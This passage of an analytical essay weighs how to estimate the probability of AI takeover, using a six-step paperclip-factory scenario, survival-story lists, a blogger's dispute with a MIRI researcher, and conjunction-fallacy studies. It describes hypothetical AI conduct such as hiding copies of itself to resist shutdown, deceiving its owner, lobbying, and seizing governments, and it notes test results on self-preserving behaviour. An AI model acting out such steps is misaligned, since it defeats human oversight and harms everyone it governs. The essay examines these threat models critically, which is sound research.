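The total is 23 per cent, about three and a half times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if each factor takes account of what the earlier steps have revealed about the AI:

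| Step | Chance that the AI is strong, given that it has got this far | Chance of passing this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 61% | 77% |
| 4 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% |
| 6 | 91% | 91% |

The later probabilities in this example are higher because most ordinary AIs have already failed, not because the steps get easier. An AI that reaches step 6 is very probably a strong one. Somebody who gave step 6 a probability of 63.5 per cent would be overlooking how unusual an AI must be to reach it.

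Some of the factory scenario's real steps would be less informative. Almost any competent AI could improve a plant, so passing step 1 would reveal very little about the AI's strength. If strong and ordinary AIs both had a 95 per cent chance of passing steps 1 and 2, the chance that the AI was strong would still be 30 per cent at the start of step 3. Hiding copies of itself at step 3 would be much more revealing, because it would show that the AI was able and willing to act against its owner, and both would matter at step 5.

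Dependence between steps can also make a chain less likely. If each success alarms people, passing one step reduces the chance of passing the next. Suppose the chance starts at 63.5 per cent and falls by five percentage points at every step, to 38.5 per cent at step 6. The chance of completing all six is then 1.6 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent if it stayed at 63.5 per cent for every step. The later chances would also be lower if, as Hanania claims, each step is harder than the last. An AI that has come far may be stronger than expected but also face more determined opponents, so Yudkowsky's point about Trump is not a reason to raise all the later chances.

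Carlsmith and Soares discuss which hidden facts might connect the premises about AI. Carlsmith suggests very rapid progress, a generally incompetent response from society, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. But he sees no obvious reason why, for example, the difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when powerful AI arrives. Someone who thinks two premises are strongly linked should be able to say what links them. If the link is important enough, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise, as the example above does with the AI's strength.

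### Other routes to the same end

An outcome can be much more likely than any single route to it if there are many routes. Suppose there are ten ways for an AI to gain control of Earth, each with a 3 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

Routes are rarely independent, though. Suppose all ten require an AI that far outclasses its opponents, that such an AI has a 30 per cent chance of existing, and that each route has a 10 per cent chance of working if it does. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 20 per cent. If the routes were so similar that they all worked or all failed together, that chance would be 3 per cent. A long list of routes therefore raises the probability of success much only if the routes could fail for different reasons.

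*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how a second route enters the calculation. In its model, disaster can follow if transformative AI appears (probability *p*₁), takes over (*p*₂) and has goals that conflict with human ones (*p*₃). But it can also follow if the AI's goals agree with human ones and the AI is "non-corrigible" (*p*₄), meaning roughly that people can't correct it. The total is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

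If every probability is 50 per cent, the first route contributes 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25 per cent. Leaving out the second would understate the risk by a third.

Carlsmith accepts that his six premises don't cover every route either, so he calls his result a lower bound. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He added only a percentage point or two for such cases. He explained to Soares that almost any story of this kind includes enormous damage and the loss of human power, so his premises could not miss much.

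The factory story has far more specific steps, and it is easy to confuse it with broader claims:

- The factory AI gains control of Earth by these six steps.
- The factory AI gains control of Earth by some route.
- Some AI gains control of Earth.
- Humans lose control of their governments, whether or not any AI gains it.

Each of these claims includes the ones above it, so the probability can only rise or stay the same down the list. For example, the AI might use force instead of lobbying, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, or an AI built for something other than paperclips might take control first. In Critch's production web, humans lose control although no single AI rules. A sceptic who shows that lobbying would never lead to world government has therefore answered only the first claim. But believing the last claim, even with good reasons, doesn't justify equal confidence in the story about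 the paperclip factory.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. Instead of listing what has to happen for AI to destroy humanity, the three philosophers list the ways in which humanity could survive, and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
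- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The calculation again uses the chain rule, multiplying the probability of no technical plateau by the probability of no ban given no plateau, and so on. If each of the four stories has an even chance of coming true when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

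Cappelen and colleagues think this shifts the burden of proof. A sceptic who calls stories of destruction speculative must still believe in some story of survival, and each of those has problems. For example, a ban has to last even though every country would gain by breaking it, and oversight has to keep getting more reliable as AI grows more powerful. They conclude that ruling out any significant risk of destruction would require unreasonable confidence in the survival stories.

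How confident an optimist must be depends on how much risk counts as significant. To get the risk below 1 per cent, an optimist must give each of the four stories about a 68 per cent chance, which doesn't sound extreme. Getting it below 0.1 per cent takes about 82 per cent for each. Here too, reluctance to give extreme numbers lowers the estimated risk, because the method still multiplies four probabilities to find the chance of disaster.

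Like steps, the stories can depend on one another. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each story has a 90 per cent chance of failing; if not, each has a 40 per cent chance. The average is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages again gives a 6 per cent chance that all the stories fail, but the true figure is 15 per cent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly argues that someone with no view either way should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection are related.

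The method can also overstate the risk if the list leaves out a way to survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them hostile to human goals and beyond human control. If one tried to take over, the others might stop it. Humanity would then survive even though nothing had reached a plateau, the AIs didn't share human goals and people weren't overseeing them. If this story has a 30 per cent chance of coming true when the other four fail, leaving it out raises the estimated risk from 4.4 per cent to 6.25 per cent.

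A final story called "anything else" would complete the list, but as Dung points out, nobody can estimate the probability of a category when they have no idea what is in it.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add worlds with many AIs as a fifth story. But they doubt they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably on it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know the common reasons from seeing many people miss parties, and we have never seen a species survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

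A list of survival conditions can also make survival look too unlikely. In an example from Soares, who does not endorse the numbers, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 per cent) and competent, safety-conscious researchers (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting every condition, for instance if it had 15 years and an easy problem. The example treats optional stages as required, which here makes disaster look too likely.

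Dung suggests using both methods. A list of ways to be destroyed underestimates the risk if it misses some, and a list of ways to survive overestimates it if it misses some, so the true risk should lie between the two results. If the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful test, but the bounds account only for missing items, not for wrong probabilities. If Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise 5 should be 10 per cent, his result is not a lower bound.

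The two results also have to concern the same event. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They count humanity as not surviving if it goes extinct, comes close to extinction, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices about people's own lives. They do not count a world in which AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom, so the factory AI could complete all six steps and humanity would still have survived by their definition.

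### A dispute over five stages

A recent argument between two writers who both take AI risk seriously shows how these points work in practice. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, will kill or disempower everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a long reply. The Bulldog's estimate has five stages, each of which is a way to avoid disaster:

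| Way to avoid disaster, if the ones above it fail | Chance that it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents. | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals. | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods solve the problem. | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut such AI down. | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity. | 20% | 2.6% |

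Harms accuses the Bulldog of all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. The Bulldog had anticipated this charge, answering that every number was conditional on the earlier stages failing. Harms accepts that the Bulldog avoids the most obvious errors, but says that writing "given the above" beside a number doesn't mean someone has really imagined a world where the earlier stages failed.

We can test the objection on the third row. If ordinary training has failed to give AI acceptable goals, the problem is probably harder than the Bulldog assumed, so better methods are less likely to solve it. Lowering their chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent doubles the final risk to 5.2 per cent. If those methods have failed too, perhaps developers are also worse at noticing danger. Also lowering the chance of a shutdown from 60 to 40 per cent raises the risk to 7.8 per cent. These two moderate corrections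 triple the original result, so the objection matters. But early failures might frighten people into working harder on safety, which would partly cancel the corrections.

Better conditioning alone doesn't bring the estimate close to the book's conclusion. For the risk to reach 50 per cent with the first row unchanged, each of the other four ways out would need about an 86 per cent chance of failing. Pointing out a bias in the method doesn't give a reason to believe that ordinary training, better methods and shutdowns will nearly always fail.

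Harms also objects to the Bulldog's remark that taking the "outside view" of each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, not by its details. As a counterexample, Harms splits survival into a hundred single years and gives humanity a 99 per cent chance in each. This implies a 63 per cent chance of destruction within a century, even though the yearly figure sounds cautious. The example counts against careless pessimists as much as optimists, since whoever chooses what to split up can push the answer either way.

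The complaint about missing routes is partly right. Harms lists several: people could misuse an AI that does what they ask, a single rogue AI could hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if most AIs were safe, or humans could lose power gradually. The Bulldog's 2.6 per cent doesn't cover misuse, but the same review gives a separate figure of about 8 per cent for human extinction or disempowerment through AI in other ways. The two figures add up to roughly 10 per cent, about four times the 2.6 per cent in dispute. Much of this part of the disagreement is therefore about which routes the 2.6 per cent covers.

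An unclear premise caused another misunderstanding. For the second row, the Bulldog wrote about "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Harms argued at length that this method can't make an AI safe, because it rewards telling people what they want to hear. A reader then suggested that the Bulldog had used the term loosely to mean current training methods in general. Harms added a note admitting that, if so, much of that section might not apply.

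The remaining disagreement is mostly about evidence. The Bulldog thinks today's AI models are generally friendly and expects more of the same training to keep them that way. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that most only look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.

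## What separates a credible chain of reasoning from a merely vivid one?

A chain of reasoning is credible when there is a mechanism by which each step makes the next more likely, and that mechanism still looks strong after allowing for easier options and human resistance. Vivid detail is a poor guide to credibility because each added detail can make a story more convincing but less likely to be true.

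### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a detailed scenario than to one part of it. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for invasion and suspension together.

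An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension, because every future that contains both events contains the suspension. Yet the longer story received more than three times the probability. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think it arises because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause happened than to judge how likely both are to happen. A suspension would have been quite likely after an invasion, and that higher probability raises people's estimate for the two together.

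Another of their experiments is closer to the paperclip story. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that option read that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 per cent did. Adding the motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability.

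The factory story has a motive at every step. The AI hires lobbyists because a limit holds back production, and it takes over a government because governments set the limits. These motives make the steps easier to believe, but an AI is less likely to take over a government for this particular reason than for any reason at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that people also tend to overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail in at least one of many possible ways.

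The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have thought of a danger the others had overlooked. If so, the group with the shorter question gave too low a number. We can't tell from the study which group was further from the truth. A vivid takeover story may likewise lead a reader to overestimate the probability of that story, or may reveal that the reader had put the chance of a takeover by any route too low. Either way, it helps to estimate both probabilities and check that the broader claim has the higher one.

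### How well the finding has held up

Most of the dispute has been about a simpler problem, which describes Linda as 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was misleading people. "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means people of either kind, so some readers might take "bank tellers and feminists" to include all feminists. Hertwig and Kahneman tested this, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They gave separate groups one description each and asked how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it. Hertwig expected the conjunction effect to vanish with the clearer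 wording "and are", and Kahneman expected it to remain.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the experiment with 1,032 people. The table gives the average answers.

| Description | 2001, with one other question | 2001, on its own | 2001, with five other questions | 2021, on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
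| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction held only when people answered the question on its own, and the larger repeat of that version contradicted it. Mellers and colleagues ended their project without agreeing. The effect doesn't appear with every example. In the 2021 study it was absent for James, a rebellious young man from a bohemian family, when people judged how likely he was to be a Republican or both a Republican and an artist. It seems reliable for Linda. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found it twice, with average ratings of about 2.4 for the bank teller and 3.4 for the feminist bank teller on a six-point probability scale.

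Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, tested chains of events more directly. They asked 215 physicians about outcomes that depend on two steps, such as a baby turning to a better position during labour and the mother then delivering it without surgery. Of the physicians, 78 per cent rated the whole sequence at least as likely as one of its steps. Their estimates for the sequence were, on average, 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the product of their estimates for the steps. Asking about the steps first made no significant difference, and only one physician gave exactly the right product.

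These doctors erred in the opposite direction from the one Yudkowsky warns about, because judging the whole sequence directly gave them a higher figure than multiplying the probabilities of its steps. We can't tell from the gap which of their numbers were wrong. A hospital could check them by counting deliveries, but estimates of the chance of an AI takeover can't be checked that way.

Asking for a number of cases instead of a percentage sometimes reduces errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. The share making this error fell to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men, and to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. For the factory scenario, one could imagine 100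 companies that each put such an AI in charge of a plant, then estimate in how many the AI would get a law changed, and in how many of those it would go on to dominate a government.

### Where believers go wrong

One common error is to let a word change its meaning partway through an argument. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds this in the use of "goal-directed". The argument is that companies will want goal-directed AI, and that goal-directed AI will want to control everything that affects its goal. The first claim uses the term for a system that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, but the second uses it for a maximiser, so both claims could be true without the conclusion following.

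Grace imagines a range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat to one that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building "a vast mining empire". In between, a cleverer thermostat might also open and close the windows. A buyer would pay for some of these improvements, but would stop well short of the mining empire. A robot could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of fixed rules, with no tendency to look for new ways of making houses tidy.

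Omohundro's claim about systems "of any design" partly depends on the idea that an advanced system will make itself more consistent until it acts like a maximiser. Grace accepts that systems face some pressure in this direction but doubts that it always turns them into maximisers. Suppose an AI prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally, it still prefers apples to oranges and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before.

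This criticism applies when somebody uses the thought experiment to predict what a real factory's AI will do, but not to the thought experiment itself, where the AI is a maximiser by definition. The first claim has become much stronger since 2022, because companies now use AI agents that pursue objectives for long periods, which they hardly did then. The second claim has not strengthened as much. In the office tasks of *Instrumental Choices*, most models left a blocked job unfinished when a forbidden shortcut would have completed it. A maximiser of task success would have taken the shortcut.

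Another error is to treat a possible path as the predicted one. In 2014, the LessWrong post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked readers how an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of substantial physical resources. One reader's "most likely scenario" was a chain of computer break-ins. The AI exploits a published security flaw, then uses the passwords and software keys it finds on each computer to enter more. Eventually it controls nearly every computer and operates factory robots.

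Each of these steps is possible, but the reader gave no reason to think this path more likely than others. Another reader compared this path with Stuxnet, a malicious program that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever sent it could damage the centrifuges but not use them to build a weapon. A story about an AI that can break machines is still missing the step where it makes them do useful work.

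*Polyscene* (2026), a paper on planning with scenarios, formally defines plausibility. It requires every action in a plausible scenario to be possible at that point, begin a plan that serves the actor's goal, and be causally connected to the rest of the story. In one example, an oil-style embargo by a cartel counts as intentional because it raises the cartel's score from 0 to 1. The definition doesn't require the embargo to be the cartel's best option. A scenario in which an AI takes over a government to make more paperclips could therefore meet these conditions even if moving the factory abroad would produce more.

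Believers also leave out how opponents would respond. Another reader of the 2014 request suggested that an AI could gain resources legally by running a very successful company, and imagined that an AI was behind the rise of Google. Someone asked in reply how the company would get past anti-monopoly law, and whether an AI chief executive could do things outside the normal role. It might negotiate a merger, but the staff would probably object if it hired scientists to make nerve gas. Grace makes the general point that opponents improve too. Customers soon become more resistant to better advertising, and a brilliant AI prosecutor faces a brilliant AI defence lawyer.

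### Where sceptics go wrong

Sceptics often refute one story and conclude that no story could work. Hanania's example of Xi Jinping counts against a takeover by persuasion but not one by force. In the 2014 discussion, one reader parodied takeover stories with one set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, wins all the financial work of the big companies and takes over the world. The reader has a fair point that an AI gains little from a technology that everyone else will soon have too, but this counts only against stories that depend on the AI having a monopoly on the technology.

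A better method is to find a premise that many stories share. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines two of the best-known ones. In the first, an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. In the second, training teaches the AI to value reward itself, and the AI seizes control to get more reward. The essay argues that both stories require an AI that forms lasting preferences about the world, beyond its current task, and plans to satisfy them. Evidence that training rarely produces such an AI would therefore weaken both. It would not rule out Critch's production web or Kulveit and colleagues' gradual loss of influence, because neither requires an AI to plan a takeover.

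Some sceptics argue with the AI as if it were a person they could win over. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* gives the example of somebody who tells a paperclip maximiser to keep humans alive because it could trade with them. Trade would produce some clips, but the AI isn't looking for a reason to be kind. It will keep searching until it finds whatever produces the most clips, which might be replacing the humans with machines. Telling it that people's varied experience could give it good suggestions fails for the same reason, since it might get more ideas from simulations.

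Arbital suggests imagining a machine that has no mind to persuade and produces whatever output leads to the most paperclips. Another suggestion is to study the history of biology. Before the 1960s, biologists often argued that animals limited their own breeding to protect the environment, because that seemed a pleasant outcome for natural selection to produce.

This is a useful discipline, and it gives us reason to doubt Hanania's conclusion that a really intelligent AI would settle for making its company more efficient, since that is the course its owners would like best. However, Arbital compares the number of clips an AI would make under the kind policy with the number it could make from every galaxy in reach, without accounting for how likely the AI is to succeed. If the chance of success is low enough, the AI can expect more clips from trade. Salib and Goldstein argue this way, without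 appealing to the AI's good nature.

### What concrete stories are good for

*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for ways an AI could take over that would be plausible with the technology ordinary scientists expected within 15 years. It gave two reasons. One was to prepare for them, and the other was that concrete, plausible pictures of disaster are probably more motivating than abstract arguments.

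Several readers disliked this. One called it a request for "scary stories" and said a serious analysis would first state the level of technology, the AI's goals and what it needed to operate. Another replied that governments often ask experts for worst cases to help reduce the risks.

Someone preparing for trouble needs stories about many different routes to it, including dull ones, because each may reveal a weakness to repair. Someone trying to motivate people will choose the most gripping story, and the experiments on detail suggest that readers will then overestimate how likely it is. That story may still be true, but its persuasiveness is not evidence that it is.

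Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. If there is good reason to give one detailed route to a takeover a 1 per cent chance, the total chance of a takeover must be at least 1 per cent. A single workable scenario also refutes the claim that software could never affect the physical world.

A concrete story also contains claims that people can check. The reader who imagined an AI behind Google wrote that the company controlled a very large share of the world's computing resources. Others looked for figures, and one estimated that Google owned 2 or 3 per cent of the world's servers. By then the first reader had admitted to overstating the share. Nobody could have corrected an abstract claim that a clever AI would acquire resources in this way.

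### History as evidence

People who expect a takeover often cite conquests. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expeditionary force, and Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca Empire with a few hundred men. These cases show that a small group can take over a much larger society, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, because writers choose them for having succeeded. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the expeditions that failed. The East India Company is weak evidence for the same reason. It came to rule much of India, but its French competitor did not, despite facing similar pressures, and almost no other companies have ruled any territory.

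Grace uses this last fact against the whole argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things no individual can. If these features were enough for a takeover, corporations would already have taken over. A defender can answer that corporations are restrained by the people in them, or that they aren't clever or consistent enough to take over. Grace replies that the argument then has to include those differences. Grace is right, and the factory scenario can partly do this, since its AI has no staff to disobey it and might come to expect to win a fight with the state.

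A precedent is most useful when we know why it worked. Cortés had allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. An AI could also exploit divisions among its opponents, so the comparison holds in that respect, but neither conquest is strong evidence of how an AI would fare against a united opponent.

A smaller and more recent case bears on step 3 (guarding against being stopped). In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to remove him, but keeping him out risked losing most of the staff. A factory AI might become just as hard to switch off, without ever hiding a copy of itself, if enough customers and suppliers depended on it.

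### A mechanism for every link

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, studies a chain argument common in politics, in which someone opposes a harmless-looking decision A because it might lead to a harmful decision B. Volokh thinks such arguments can be sound, though critics often treat them as a fallacy. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which A materially increases the probability that others will bring about B. To judge whether A does this, one has to explain how it would make B more likely.

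His main example is the claim that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. He lists six ways in which this might happen:

- People may come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the state grants.
- Registration may be one of many small changes that nobody bothers to resist, until together they amount to confiscation.
- A victory on registration may give supporters of gun control political momentum.
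- Registration may discourage people from buying guns, which leaves fewer owners to vote against confiscation.
- Registration tells the government where the guns are, which makes confiscation cheaper.
- The register may give police legal grounds to search the homes of registered owners.

Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible in this case. He adds that registration might also make confiscation less likely, by energising gun-rights groups or disappointing people who had hoped it would reduce crime. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he says no one can be sure that registration helped to cause it. Establishing a causal link requires a mechanism as well as the order of events, and evidence that the mechanism was strong enough.

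A real mechanism can make the next step more likely without making it highly likely, let alone inevitable, as *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another study of slippery slopes, points out. If getting one law changed raised an AI's chance of dominating the government from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the chance would be five times higher, but the AI would still fail 995 times in 1,000.

A factory AI with a fixed goal doesn't change its attitudes as voters do, so any mechanism that leads it from one step to the next has to work through its options or the people around it. The most important mechanism makes later steps easier, as when allies and money from earlier steps make a bid for control worthwhile. Officials could also help the AI gain control by ignoring each new exemption because it was minor.

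The link between step 4 (influencing particular rules) and step 5 (decisive influence over one government) depends largely on which rule the AI changes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* describes decisions that alter who holds power over later decisions, such as a change in who may vote. Getting a limit on political donations lifted would give the AI more influence over every later vote, whereas getting a limit on night-time production lifted would let it make more clips but leave the same voters and legislators to decide the next question. In the usual story, the AI lobbies about production, which only weakly supports the next step. Lobbying to change the rules of politics would be a much clearer warning.

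### Testing the six steps

The factory story becomes easier to judge if one asks the same five questions about every step:

1. By what mechanism do the earlier steps make this one more likely?
2. Under what conditions does the mechanism work?
3. Could the AI get a similar gain more cheaply?
4. How would people who object respond?
5. Does the evidence consist of many counted cases, experiments, a few precedents or only a story?

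| Step | Mechanism | Conditions | Cheaper alternatives | Opponents' response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve the plant | Less waste yields more clips | The AI controls the machines | Hardly any | The owner approves | Everyday business; AI agents in simulations |
| 2. Acquire more plants and inputs | Profits pay for expansion | The AI may spend money and still wants more output | Use the present plant better | Competitors, merger law and the owner's budget | Everyday business; models seeking control of suppliers in simulations |
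| 3. Guard against being stopped | A larger business has more output to lose and more places to hide copies | The AI expects a shutdown and looks far enough ahead | Stay useful enough that nobody wants to stop it | Monitoring, audits and an early shutdown | A minority of test runs; a few real incidents with unclear causes |
| 4. Influence particular rules | Growth runs into legal limits, and profits pay for lobbyists | A law is a binding constraint | Comply, move or buy a permit | Rival lobbies, journalists and voters | Many companies; no AI acting on its own initiative |
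| 5. Hold decisive influence over one government | Changes to political rules, or the state's dependence on the AI, shift power to it | Many laws bind at once, and influence lasts | Lobby on one rule at a time, or move abroad | Parties, courts, police and the army | Rare precedents, such as the East India Company; no experiments |
| 6. Control all governments | One state's taxes and army help against the others | The other states fail to unite | Buy ore and power abroad, or bypass governments | Every remaining state has reason to resist | No precedent and no experiment |

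Not every step depends mainly on the one before it. Step 4 depends mostly on step 2, because the AI runs into legal limits as it grows. Hiding copies of itself at step 3 does little to make lobbying more likely, and may make it riskier by giving investigators something to find. A reader who doubts that the AI would deceive its owner can therefore still accept that it would lobby.

Evidence from ordinary business stops helping at step 5. Many companies lobby, but almost none go on to dominate a state, so whether the step holds depends on how the AI would differ from them. The step is most plausible if a government has come to rely on the AI for revenue and advice, because that government would have much to lose by refusing it anything.

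The link from step 5 to step 6 is the weakest. The East India Company's conquests illustrate the mechanism, but the company never came close to ruling every state. The AI would also gain less from each additional government it controlled, because it could buy most of what it needed from countries it didn't control. Meanwhile, opposition would grow with each takeover.

Assuming a more capable AI doesn't easily fix this link. An AI that needs governments for ore, power and land is probably not strong enough to defeat all of them together. One that is strong enough could build its own mines and factories, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and would have little need to capture a state first. It might still become too powerful for any state to refuse, but by a different route. The six-step route requires an AI that is strong enough to overcome every government but still needs to govern them.

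We can use the same questions to find weak links in reassuring stories. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60 per cent chance that a near miss would lead people to shut dangerous AI down. Fear would produce this response only if the near miss were visible, people agreed on its cause and no country expected to gain by carrying on. Companies that profit from the AI would resist, and they could offer new safety measures as a cheaper alternative. The evidence comes mainly from how people have reacted to other dangerous technologies, so this link needs as much defence as the claim that an AI would move from lobbying to governing.
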